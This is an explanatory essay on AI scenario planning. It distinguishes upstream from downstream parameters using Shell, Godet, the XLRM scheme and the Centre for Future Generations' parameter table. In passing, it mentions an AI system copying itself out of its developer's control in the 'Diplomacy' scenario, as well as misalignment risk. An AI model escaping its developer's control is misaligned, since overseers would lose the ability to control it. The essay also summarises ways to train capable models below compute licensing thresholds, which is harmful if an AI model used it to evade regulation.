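# Upstream and downstream parameters in AI scenario planning

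## What upstream and downstream mean in a scenario

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. The planner describes several plausible futures and asks how a given policy or investment would fare in each. The oil company Shell developed a well-known version around 1970. Governments and climate researchers have since built their own, and in recent years planners have also applied scenario planning to AI.

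To build a scenario, planners choose features that can vary, such as how fast AI systems improve or whether the United States and China sign an agreement. Some of these features drive others. If a war cuts the supply of chips, AI developers have less computing power, which has further effects. A feature is upstream when it affects the outcome through other features in the scenario, and downstream when those other features largely determine it. Planners who confuse the two may work on an effect instead of its cause, or count one uncertainty as two.

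### Scenario planning and forecasting

A forecast gives a number, such as a growth rate for next year, a median date or a 20 percent chance, but scenario planners can work without one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five versions of 2030 and does not assess how likely they are. Its users test a draft policy against all five to find where it would fail.

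The classic argument for working this way comes from Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an article about his decade as head of Shell's business environment division. He wrote that forecasts are often right because the world often does not change, so people come to trust them. But they fail at turning points, when users need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for the US economy in 1982 was 2.1 percent growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this problem, and he wanted managers to treat uncertainty as a permanent feature of their business and reason about where it came from.

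AI is harder to forecast than the US economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level general systems within one to four years. Different definitions explain only part of this spread. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reached very different conclusions.

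Discussion doesn't seem to help much either. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) debated existential risks for months. Their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value, but they object to how forecasts are used. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether they could change that figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions instead, such as how the expected path of AI would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Convergence Analysis also treats forecasting and scenario planning as complements. If a strategy works in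 some scenarios and fails in others, it is worth forecasting which group of scenarios is more likely. Answering a conditional question requires some view of what affects what, and planners begin with that view when they sort features into upstream and downstream.

### The terms

A *parameter* is a feature of the world that could turn out in more than one way and that matters to the decision. Other writers call it a variable, factor, dimension or descriptor. In AI governance, the usage goes back to Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology for the Institute for Law & AI. Maas defined "strategic parameters" as the facts about the world that largely determine what kind of problem the governance of advanced AI poses. He divided them into technical parameters (when advanced AI arrives, whether anyone can make it safe), deployment parameters (who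 develops it, and how many actors there are) and governance parameters (which legal and political instruments work).

A parameter is strategic if a different value would call for a different course of action. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that cooperative development of AI looks best if alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is easy and there is plenty of time, and that the case for it weakens as alignment gets harder or time gets shorter. Two people who disagree about those two parameters will therefore back different policies even if they want the same outcome.

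A *state* is one of the values a parameter can take, such as "agreement signed" or "no agreement". A *scenario* is a possible future described by one state for each chosen parameter, usually with a story that connects them. In the British scenario Take-Off, for instance, capability accelerates, misaligned systems pose severe risks, many people lose their jobs, and developers neglect safety as they race each other.

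A *causal link* is the claim that changing one parameter would change another, which is stronger than saying that the two tend to move together. Investment in AI and public alarm about AI could rise together for years only because both respond to more capable systems. In that case, calming the public would not change investment.

A *lever* is a parameter that the user of the scenarios can change by their own decision. LawAI uses the word more broadly, for any tool with which an important actor can affect the outcome, the strategic parameters or the choices of other important actors. Both definitions tie a lever to a particular actor, and Convergence Analysis notes that a parameter that is rigid for one actor may be a lever for another. The US government can change its export controls on chips, for example, but a European ministry has to take them as given. The Government Office for Science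 kept British government policy out of all five of its scenarios because its readers want to vary that policy themselves.

A *shock* is a sudden event that starts outside the modelled system, such as a war or a recession. Whether an event counts as a shock depends on where the planner has drawn the system's boundary.

### One chain

A single chain of causes runs through much of the work on AI scenarios:

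chip supply disruption → slower compute growth → later automated AI R&D → changed misalignment risk

Every link in this chain appears in the reasoning that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published as the basis for its five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The chain starts with a Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine of Taiwan that cuts off chips from TSMC, the island's main chip manufacturer. With fewer chips, developers cannot expand their *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, as fast as they had planned. Slower growth in compute makes it less likely that they will soon reach *automated AI R&D*, where AI systems do enough AI research to speed it up substantially (the Centre's threshold is a factor of three). Without that speed-up, AI systems are less likely to become highly capable and to act on their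 own, which lowers the risk from *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Each arrow in the drawing depends on conditions that aren't shown. For example, the step from compute to automated research holds only while AI progress needs large amounts of compute. LawAI applies the same condition to policies that regulate AI through compute. It observes that if progress instead required new scientific ideas, a small team without a large computing budget might suddenly build a very powerful system. In that case, a chip shortage would have much less effect.

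The last item reads "changed" rather than "lower" because the chain is only one route from Taiwan to misalignment. The Centre for Future Generations also expects a disruption there to make an AI arms race between the United States and China more likely, and it expects an arms race to tempt developers to cut corners on safety. So the same disruption lowers the risk by delaying powerful systems and raises it by making an arms race more likely. The arrows don't show which effect is larger, so a planner also needs an estimate of the strength of each link.

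A parameter is upstream or downstream only in relation to something else. Compute growth, for example, is downstream of chip supply and upstream of automated AI R&D. The labels also depend on the outcome the planner cares about. A chip manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory cares about future demand for chips, and the capability of AI systems is upstream of that outcome, although it came near the end of the chain above. The labels depend on which parameters the planner includes, too. If the planner leaves out chip supply, compute growth becomes the start of the chain, and the effects of its causes appear as unexplained variation.

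Two competent teams can therefore label the same parameter differently. The Centre for Future Generations classed job losses as downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. By contrast, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate parameter in its second set of scenarios, having included it under adoption in the first, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. If the same level of adoption can leave employment either intact or badly damaged, labour displacement adds information that adoption does not. The teams disagree about the world as well as about labels, and evidence could in principle settle the disagreement.

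A parameter's position also does not determine its importance. A parameter far upstream may hardly affect the outcome if a link between it and the outcome is weak.

### Lists, trees and networks

People who build scenarios work with three kinds of structure that are easy to confuse, since all of them contain the same parameters.

A list is the simplest way to set out a scenario's parameters. The Government Office for Science uses six, including capability, adoption and global cooperation. Kilian and colleagues, in a paper that Convergence Analysis reviews, list 14 parameters with a total of 47 states, enough for more than 15 million combinations. A bare list doesn't show which parameters affect which, so it places none upstream or downstream of another, although readers often take the order of the items for a ranking. It also allows every combination of states until somebody gives a reason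 to rule one out.

In a tree, the planner arranges events as forks, and each path from the trunk to a tip is one scenario. Shell's planners drew their 1973 scenarios in roughly this way, as a river that splits into branches after a stretch of rapids. Trees are good for telling stories, but they mislead about causes, because the reader tends to take an earlier fork for the cause of a later one. For example, a tree might fork first on whether China blockades Taiwan and then on whether researchers find a reliable method of alignment. Reversing the order of the forks would produce the same four scenarios. The planner can draw either tree without believing that a blockade helps or hinders alignment research.

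A causal network commits the planner to saying which parameters affect which. Each parameter is a point, each arrow is a causal link, and one parameter is upstream of another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Convergence Analysis gives the example of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, in which Clarke and colleagues connect 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another. With such a network, a planner can enter a policy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects. But the network is fragile. It takes a lot of work to get right before it is useful, and the reviewer at Convergence Analysis doubts that a straightforward diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented dynamics. This objection is reasonable, but a planner who won't draw the arrows will usually still assume some of the same causal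 links.

### Where the distinction came from

Shell's planners developed their version of the idea after a failure. Around 1970, the company's French subsidiary combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. According to Wack, these were of little help to decision-makers. But by studying how the uncertainties interacted, the planners learned that some things they had thought open were already settled. They began to separate *critical uncertainties* from *predetermined elements*, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded.

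Wack's example is the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on its upper reaches, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later. Anyone who knows about the rain and how the river runs can predict this.

The planners then reasoned about oil the same way. They compared each exporting country's reserves with its capacity to spend oil revenue usefully at home, and found that no country had plenty of both. The countries that could pump much more oil had little reason to, while demand from importing countries was rising fast. By 1973 the planners regarded a sharp price rise as predetermined, though they did not know when it would come or how high prices would go. Their September 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. The result is impressive, but Wack ran the exercise himself and wrote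 it up twelve years later, and one success cannot show how often planners wrongly call something predetermined. By his account, at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

Predetermined and upstream are different ideas, though the Ganges example contains both. "Predetermined" describes what the planner knows about a factor, while "upstream" describes the factor's effect on others. Rain that has already fallen is upstream and certain, so the flood downstream is predictable. A blockade of Taiwan is also upstream, but it is uncertain, which makes everything downstream of it uncertain too. The Government Office for Science still uses Shell's vocabulary when it calls its six parameters critical uncertainties, meaning the factors that are both most influential and still highly uncertain.

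Ranking parameters by their influence on one another began in France. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, a report for the French atomic energy commission, Duperrin and Godet (1973) complained that forecasters extrapolated from the few things they could measure, when the things they could not measure might be decisive. They listed 51 factors relevant to the future of nuclear power, from the cost of electricity to the sharing of responsibility in society, and ranked them by influence, counting effects that pass through intermediate factors as well as direct ones. They also picked out *variables-cibles* (targets), whose development they wanted to explain, and *variables de commande* (levers), which a decision-maker could act on. They acknowledged that their variables were subjective judgements about whether events would occur and how those events would affect each other.

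*Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, a later handbook chapter by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, sets out the mature form of these terms. Determinant variables, also called input variables, influence much of the system and depend on little of it. Result variables do the reverse. Relay variables are both influential and dependent, which makes the system unstable because a change to one of them can feed back on itself. The French foresight organisation Futuribles calls the most important variables in a system "driving" variables.

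The Centre for Future Generations suggests that if China moved on Taiwan mainly to control chip production, it would probably do so as a last resort, out of fear of falling behind in AI. AI capability and chip supply would then affect each other, creating a boomerang in the Taiwan chain, and the "shock" would come from inside the system. Arcade and colleagues point out that variables in a circle like this cannot be assigned to levels, so the hierarchy from top to bottom breaks down at that point.

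The two traditions also differ on what a planner should do with an upstream parameter. Arcade and colleagues consider the determinant variables the most crucial elements in the system, while the Centre for Future Generations left out its upstream parameters and built scenarios only from the "core" ones lower down. Focusing on upstream parameters can make sense for a planner looking for places to intervene, and leaving them out can make sense for one who wants a small number of clearly different futures.

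The planner starts by choosing the outcome, since every label depends on it, and listing parameters that might affect it. The planner then sorts the list, either by argument, as the Centre for Future Generations did, or by scoring each parameter's influence on every other in a matrix, as Godet did. The next step is to draw the causal graph and look for evidence for each arrow. After that, the planner combines states into scenarios, decides whether to assign probabilities to the branches and, if there is a simulation model, finds out which inputs affect the result most. Events then test the links, sometimes quickly. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios avoided an oil crisis only by assuming about ten years of low economic growth, and a boom ruled it out within a year.

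## Choosing the outcome and listing the parameters

Before listing parameters, a planner has to settle the decision, the outcome, the date for judging the outcome, and whose possible actions to consider. A specific decision, such as whether our government should require a licence for large training runs, gives the planner a reason to leave things out. A list of parameters for "the future of AI" would never end, because almost everything bears on it.

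Choosing the outcome takes more care. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield argues for regulation based on training compute and wants governments to reach a point where frontier training runs are "known, risk-assessed, safe and secure". This goal combines several outcomes, and a government could achieve one without the others. For example, it might know about every run but fail to stop a dangerous one. A planner worried about accidents will also list different parameters from one worried about theft.

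Which parameters can still change depends on the date when the outcome will be judged. If the government will judge its licensing law at the end of 2027, the number of companies able to train a frontier model is close to fixed, because new data centres take time to build. If it will judge the law in 2035, that number could change a lot by then.

Belfield's scheme covers training runs inside a country and runs by companies headquartered there, so a country with few such companies has no lever over most frontier training.

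### The XLRM scheme

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a way to keep these things apart in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study for RAND. They sort whatever matters to a decision into four groups:

- X, the external (or exogenous) uncertainties: factors outside the decision-makers' control that may affect whether a strategy succeeds.
- L, the levers: near-term actions that the decision-makers can combine into strategies.
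- R, the relationships: the ways in which the factors affect one another, and so how the future unfolds for a given choice of levers and a given set of uncertainties.
- M, the measures: the standards by which decision-makers and other interested people rank the resulting futures.

The order of the letters is only a convention, and it is usually easier to begin with L and M.

The study's example is global sustainability over the twenty-first century. To find the Xs, the team read what the opposing camps had written and extracted the assumptions, including unstated ones, on which each camp's proposals depended. Much of the disagreement between people who feared limits to growth and people who saw none was about whether the decoupling rate, which is how fast innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of economic output, would exceed the rate of economic growth. The same method is a good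 way to start a list for AI, since people who disagree about licensing often disagree about some fact that neither side has stated.

The only lever at first was a pollution tax, meant to speed up decoupling. There were four measures, because people disagree about what a good future is. One counted income and longevity in rich countries only, another counted them for the whole world, and the other two added the state of the environment to each of these. A policy can therefore do well on the first measure but badly on the last.

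For the licensing question, a first attempt might look like this:

| Group | Entries for the licensing decision |
|---|---|
| L | Whether to require a licence; the size of run that needs one; the safety tests a developer must pass |
| X | How much compute it takes to train a dangerous model; whether other countries require licences; how much testing developers would do without a law |
| R | How testing changes the chance of catching a dangerous model; how a licence requirement changes where companies train |
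| M | Serious incidents up to the end of 2030; large runs the government did not know about; the cost to developers |

The size of training run that needs a licence makes a large difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. The proposed thresholds for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and those for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵. Each range spans a factor of a thousand, so a planner should test "licences for large runs" at more than one threshold.

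The entry about testing in the X row includes the words "without a law" because how much testing developers actually do will depend partly on the licence. Listing that actual amount would put a lever's effect among the external uncertainties. The RAND team dealt with the same problem by defining its economic growth rates as those that would occur without environmental damage or policies to prevent it.

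A strict licence might drive companies to train their models abroad, so the planner has to derive training location from the relationships. If the planner listed it as an X, some scenarios would have every company staying in the country however strict the licence was. In general, a parameter belongs in X only if nothing else in the analysis determines it, which excludes downstream parameters.

### How the British office chose its uncertainties

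The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had a harder job, because its scenarios serve every ministry and cannot start from one decision. For the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), it consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, then cut the 32 resulting combinations to five scenarios. The work had to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the office acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence because of the short deadline.

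A factor that is important but not uncertain goes into every scenario as background. In the June 2026 edition, for instance, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

For that edition the office reviewed the five uncertainties and decided that they still captured the main ones. After comments from peer reviewers, it renamed some of them ("safety" became "security", for example) and made two substantive changes. One was to split labour displacement from adoption, which helps distinguish two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers. The two uncertainties aren't fully independent, since the office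 also thinks that large-scale displacement would require high adoption. Another drawback is that adding a sixth uncertainty doubles the number of combinations to 64, because each uncertainty has two extremes.

The other change moved resource constraints, such as shortages of compute and data, out of the uncertainty about ownership and access and into capability. The office's reason is that constraints have "a more direct correlation" with capability. That is plausible, since less compute means slower progress, but in the office's own scenarios constraints also affect adoption and access. In Augmented Growth, limited compute is one reason people stay involved in most tasks, and in Open Frontier it pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Capability now contains compute, data, algorithmic efficiency and automated AI R&D, so this single parameter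 covers several links in the chain that starts with Taiwan's chips. A ministry that wants to know what a chip shortage would do has to separate them again.

The office left British policy out of both editions. In XLRM terms, British policy is the lever, and the scenarios supply the external conditions for testing it. If a scenario already included a successful British licensing law, a minister who tested a licensing law against it would learn nothing. The office admits that this makes the scenarios artificial in one respect, because nobody expects the British government to do nothing until 2030. It also makes them gloomier, because they show harms that might happen without a British response, and a reader who took them for forecasts would be misled. The scenarios do include other governments' policies, which are sometimes hard to separate from Britain's. In Augmented Growth, for example,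 allies agree on shared safety standards, and it is hard to see how that happens without Britain deciding anything.

The office's scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. But the office notes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is tightly restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that there might then be less labour displacement too. None of the five new scenarios has this combination. In Take-Off, the only one in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, developers and users hurry to adopt it. The first edition included a scenario with this combination, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use. Anyone whose policy depends on wide adoption should probably test it against that older scenario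 too.

The Department of Health and Social Care has since adapted the scenarios, and its version shows how much a list of parameters depends on the decision. The department treated high capability as given because it was asking how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It partly redefined "global cooperation" as whether Britain builds or buys its AI. Its three scenarios all include advanced AI, which is sensible for planning how to deploy such systems, but the department cannot use them to test how a plan that relies on advanced AI would fare if progress slowed.

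### Parameters one at a time

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, by contrast, chose a definite outcome in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a short version of their study for the legal site Verfassungsblog. They asked whether European regulators could still detect and remedy breaches of competition law, then considered the effect of each of six parameters with all else equal.

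Hua and Belfield argued that more capable AI would make enforcement harder, because a company could use it to conceal a cartel. Faster development would also weaken enforcement, since a fine imposed years later does not bring back competitors that have left the market. Enforcement would be easier if compute is the main bottleneck for AI progress, because regulators can measure compute and transfer it between companies more easily than talent or data. A system made of many separate services would be easier to monitor and break up than a single agent. Market power would be easier to prove for a monopolist than for one company among many, and a private company would be easier to pursue than a state, which may have immunity. They concluded that enforcement would remain strong in many scenarios.

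This method takes little effort and is easy to follow. Convergence Analysis counted 486 combinations of the parameters in the full study, far too many to think through individually. But it pointed out that assessing parameters separately misses the effects of combining them. For example, someone might prefer easy alignment to hard alignment, and advanced AI in twenty years to advanced AI in five, but still prefer five years if alignment turns out to be easy.

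The same thing could happen in competition law. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that when AI develops slowly, regulators win 70 percent of cases against a single dominant company and 40 percent when there are many companies. When AI develops fast, they win 10 percent against the dominant company, because its rivals are gone before the ruling, and 30 percent when there are many. A planner will then find that a monopoly raises the win rate by 30 percentage points if speed is held at "slow" but lowers it by 20 if speed is held at "fast". Both results keep all else equal, so a planner who uses that phrase also needs to state the values at which the other parameters are held.

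Hua and Belfield's conclusion about "many scenarios" is weaker than it sounds, because they assessed states of single parameters and not whole scenarios. Their individual judgements may still be right. Checking pairs of parameters would catch the example above, and six parameters make only fifteen pairs.

### Making a parameter observable

A parameter such as "strong international cooperation" is of little use if two people can look at the same world in 2030 and disagree about whether it has happened. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, write that research on forecasts usually requires an event to be defined well enough to settle whether it occurred. To meet the same standard, a scenario parameter normally needs a threshold, a date and a source for judging the result.

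"Arms race" is a good term to practise on. The Government Office for Science writes of "an arms race where safety is deprioritised and adoption hastened" in Take-Off, but its glossary doesn't define the term. A planner turning that phrase into a parameter might write, "The United States and China are in an AI arms race and neglect safety." This parameter can be repaired in five steps.

1. Take out the consequences. Neglect of safety is something that a race might cause. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, expects a race to tempt developers to cut corners. If neglect is part of the definition, no evidence could ever count against that link, because a careful race would not qualify as a race. This leaves "The United States and China are racing to build advanced AI."
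2. Say who is racing. Companies compete for customers in any case, so the planner here means governments: "The US and Chinese governments each pay for advanced AI in order to get ahead of the other."
3. Replace the motive with conduct, since nobody can look up a motive: "The US and Chinese governments each spend heavily on training general-purpose AI models for military or intelligence use."
4. Replace "heavily" with a number, say $10 billion in a financial year. The figure is only an illustration. It should sit roughly where the planner's decision would change, and above current spending, or the parameter is no longer uncertain.
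5. Add the date and the source.

The resulting parameter is "In at least one financial year ending between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, the US and Chinese governments each spend at least $10 billion on training general-purpose AI models for military or intelligence use, according to published budgets or official statements." Its states are "both", "one" and "neither". Neglect of safety becomes a separate parameter with its own threshold, so the planner can ask whether one leads to the other.

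The new definition is narrower than the old one and misses secret programmes, which a real arms race might well produce. The planner could accept leaked documents or intelligence estimates as sources, but people would then argue more about whether the threshold had been reached.

### Common faults

One of the most common mistakes is to combine two parameters into one. Hua and Belfield's full study has a parameter for the "nature and relationship" of the actors, which covers both whether they are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Both companies and states can do either. The British office's "security" parameter has the same fault. It combines whether AI systems act as intended with how well malicious people can exploit them. If systems act as intended but criminals misuse them widely, it is unclear whether security should score high or low. Planners can check for this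 mistake by trying to tell a plausible story in which one half of the parameter goes up and the other goes down. If they can, they should split the parameter or drop one half.

An outcome can also go unnoticed in the definition of a cause, as neglect of safety did in the first definition of an arms race. The British office's "adoption" parameter includes adoption's effects on society. If a ministry wants to study one of those effects, such as inequality or loneliness, the scenario's description already contains part of the answer. A finding that high adoption goes with high inequality would then reflect how somebody defined the parameter.

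The third fault, a threshold that measures a stand-in, is harder to avoid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a fixed value. For AI the quantity has mostly been training compute, with the value set at 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Compute is a stand-in for what the resulting model can do, which is what governments worry about.

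Lewis, in *General capability*, describes the problem as two hops, one from a measurement to the thing measured and another from there to what people care about. For a licensing law, the first hop goes from the compute a developer reports to the compute it used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes have no independent technical way to check that the two match. The second hop, from compute to danger, is longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. These include fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Another is to let the finished model use more compute when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

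Lewis notes that a loose correlation is often good enough for ranking: the person with the higher score on a maths test is probably better at maths. Compute may likewise be a fair guide to which of two similar models is more capable. A licensing threshold is more demanding, because a single number must separate the models that need scrutiny from those that don't, and keep doing so as methods improve. Switching to another proxy doesn't remove this difficulty. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million, so cheaper chips could have brought the same model below the threshold.

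*Beyond Training* still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen, and a government may reasonably choose one because compute is easier to measure than danger. The scenario planner should then list the danger as a separate parameter, for example, "By 31 December 2030, a government testing body has reported that a model trained below the licensing threshold gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack." In scenarios where that happens, a model that the licensing law was meant to cover falls outside it.

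## How one project sorted its parameters

Even a well-defined list of parameters is usually too long. Twenty-five yes-or-no parameters can combine in more than 33 million ways, too many to write or read as scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations faced this problem in 2024, at the start of the project that produced its five AI scenarios. It published a definition and a short reason for almost every parameter it kept or dropped, so readers can check its sorting.

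### From 25 parameters to nine

The Centre's team drew up its list of 25 parameters in several rounds of internal discussion. A parameter qualified if it had *decision relevance*, meaning that a change in it could alter decisions on the scale of redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement.

To shorten the list, the team applied a second filter, which it called *causal independence*. A core parameter should sit in the middle of the causal chain, "neither too abstract (upstream) nor too derivative (downstream)". It should also be as independent of the other core parameters as possible, so that it adds variation they don't. Nine parameters met both requirements.

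The team sorted the parameters using its own judgement. Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government later commented on drafts of the scenarios. The first draft went out in September 2024.

The Centre's published lists contain 22 parameters: nine core, ten upstream and three downstream. Three more parameters are missing from the lists. The longer document by Özcan and colleagues doesn't name them either, because it contains only the scenarios and refers readers to the Centre's website for the method. The table below shortens the definitions and reasons. "Superintelligence" means AI that far outperforms people at practically everything.

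| Parameter | Definition | Class | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps, of a kind common in low- to average-paid jobs | Core | Without reliable agents, AI has limited economic impact |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them for it | Core | AI systems could improve themselves, and capability could grow exponentially |
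| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people | Core | Misuse can be catastrophic and affects the chances of an arms race or a treaty |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that reliably gives AI systems the intended goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work | Core | Misaligned advanced AI would threaten human existence |
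| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one | Core | A large lead could ease the pressure towards an arms race and let the US shape safety standards |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors | Core | The leader would have more time for alignment, and governments could intervene more easily |
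| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | Core | Large-scale misuse becomes much likelier, and no actor can get as far ahead |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI | Core | It could lead to war and to less care about safety |
| Multilateral AI safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models | Core | Without one, each actor has reason to push ahead despite the shared risk |
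| Public backlash | Over 70 percent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to stop AI progress completely | Upstream | It makes an end to scaling, and a safety agreement, more likely |
| Perceived AI consciousness | At least half of Americans regard AI systems as conscious | Upstream | It mostly affects the safety agreement |
| Data wall breached | Developers increase the supply of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold | Upstream | Otherwise scaling slows and probably stops short of automated AI R&D |
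| Global economic crisis | An external shock causes a global recession | Upstream | Developers would find less funding, making automated AI R&D less likely this decade |
| Chip supply constraints ease | Supply no longer limits the number of AI chips | Upstream | Chip shortages make automated AI R&D less likely |
| Safety threshold crossed | A leading company passes a danger level at which its own policy should make it pause | Upstream | If it did stop, this would mostly affect who leads and the chance of a treaty |
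| 2024 US presidential election | The outcome of the November 2024 vote | Upstream | It acts mainly through export controls, open-weight releases and rivalry with China |
| Sufficient information security | Leading companies can stop non-state actors from stealing models and algorithmic secrets | Upstream | Theft mostly affects open models and who is ahead |
| Taiwan hardware disruption | A Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine severely disrupts access to Taiwanese AI chips | Upstream | It could cause a recession, slow compute growth and make an arms race more likely |
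| Discontinuous take-off | A leading developer goes from 50 percent automated AI R&D to superintelligence in under a month | Upstream | It mostly raises the chance of misalignment |
| Quick AI uptake | More than a billion people use AI every week | Downstream | It depends on capability, alignment, the mix of developers and how hard they compete |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points above the baseline | Downstream | It depends largely on AI autonomy, which automated AI R&D partly captures |
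| Decisive strategic advantage | AI systems can undermine nuclear deterrence | Downstream | Superintelligence would probably make this possible |

### Supply, shocks and politics

Five of the ten upstream parameters (the data wall, chip supply, recession, Taiwan and public backlash) would speed up or hold back the growth of AI. Most of the others would affect the safety agreement or who is ahead. The sorting makes sense if the core parameters already capture these effects. If a shortage of data matters only because it delays automated AI R&D, then someone who knows whether automated AI R&D has arrived learns nothing more about the outcome by asking about data. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

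P(outcome | core, upstream) = P(outcome | core)

The Centre doesn't write this equation, but it is a fair test of how much a planner loses by leaving out an upstream parameter. The more closely the equation holds for that parameter, the smaller the loss.

Leaving out the two supply parameters, chips and training data, is fairly well justified, because developers need both to reach automated AI R&D and most of their effect on the scenarios comes through that step. But leaving them out also removes the explanation of why research was or wasn't automated, which a policymaker may need. Subsidies for chip factories, for example, could help with a shortage of chips but not with a shortage of data. The team had to supply an explanation anyway when it wrote Plateau, the scenario in which AI progress stalls. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which contains the full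 stories, Plateau assumes that developers exhaust the high-quality data on the internet, that synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and that investors pull back.

Data supply is also partly downstream. The Centre for Future Generations notes in its background evidence that developers can train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which may ease the data shortage. Better AI would then produce more data, which would in turn improve AI.

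The equation fails for the shocks, because a war over Taiwan or a global recession would change government budgets and trade even if all nine core parameters stayed the same. In mid-2025 the Centre cited forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2035 at 30 percent.

The shocks also affect each other. The Centre's reason for calling the Taiwan disruption upstream includes the claim that it could trigger a global economic crisis, which is another upstream parameter. The chain goes back further. The 2024 election affected US export controls, and the Centre's background evidence describes how those controls have cut China off from Taiwan's AI chips. That may weaken Taiwan's "Silicon Shield", the protection it gets from being too useful to attack. So "upstream" contains several layers:

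US election → export controls → Taiwan disruption → recession → less funding → later automated AI R&D

A planner who treats a Taiwan crisis and a recession as separate risks will count some recessions twice. The planner may also test a policy against a recession in which chips are plentiful, although a recession caused by a Taiwan crisis would come with a chip shortage.

The Centre called the election upstream because the new administration's policies would shape export controls, open-weight releases and the rivalry with China. That is reasonable, but a simpler reason to drop it was that the project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, so the result was known well before the scenarios appeared. By then the election was what Shell calls a predetermined element, and it belonged in the background of every scenario.

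The public backlash parameter would almost never come out as "yes", because it requires over 70 percent of Chinese citizens to want all AI progress stopped. That would take an extraordinary reversal of opinion. In Stanford AI Index figures that the Centre cites, 83 percent of people in China expected AI to do more good than harm, against 39 percent of Europeans. Much weaker opposition could still change policy. In the Diplomacy scenario, public alarm after an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control helps bring governments together, and the scenario doesn't depend on a majority in China wanting AI shut down. Planners can therefore drop the parameter as defined and lose little, but they still need a milder version of it.

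The Centre says it doesn't know whether a company that crossed its own safety threshold would find a way to carry on. If it would, the threshold parameter has little effect.

### Two definitions that don't fit their reasons

The Centre defines information security as protection against theft by *non-state* actors, but it calls the parameter upstream partly because China could catch up with the United States by stealing intellectual property. A company could meet the definition and still lose its models to a foreign intelligence service. This happens in the Centre's Arms Race scenario, where China's Ministry of State Security takes model weights from the leading American company with an insider's help. The planner needs separate parameters for criminal and state theft, because theft by criminals would mainly lead to misuse, while theft by a rival state would mainly narrow the gap between countries.

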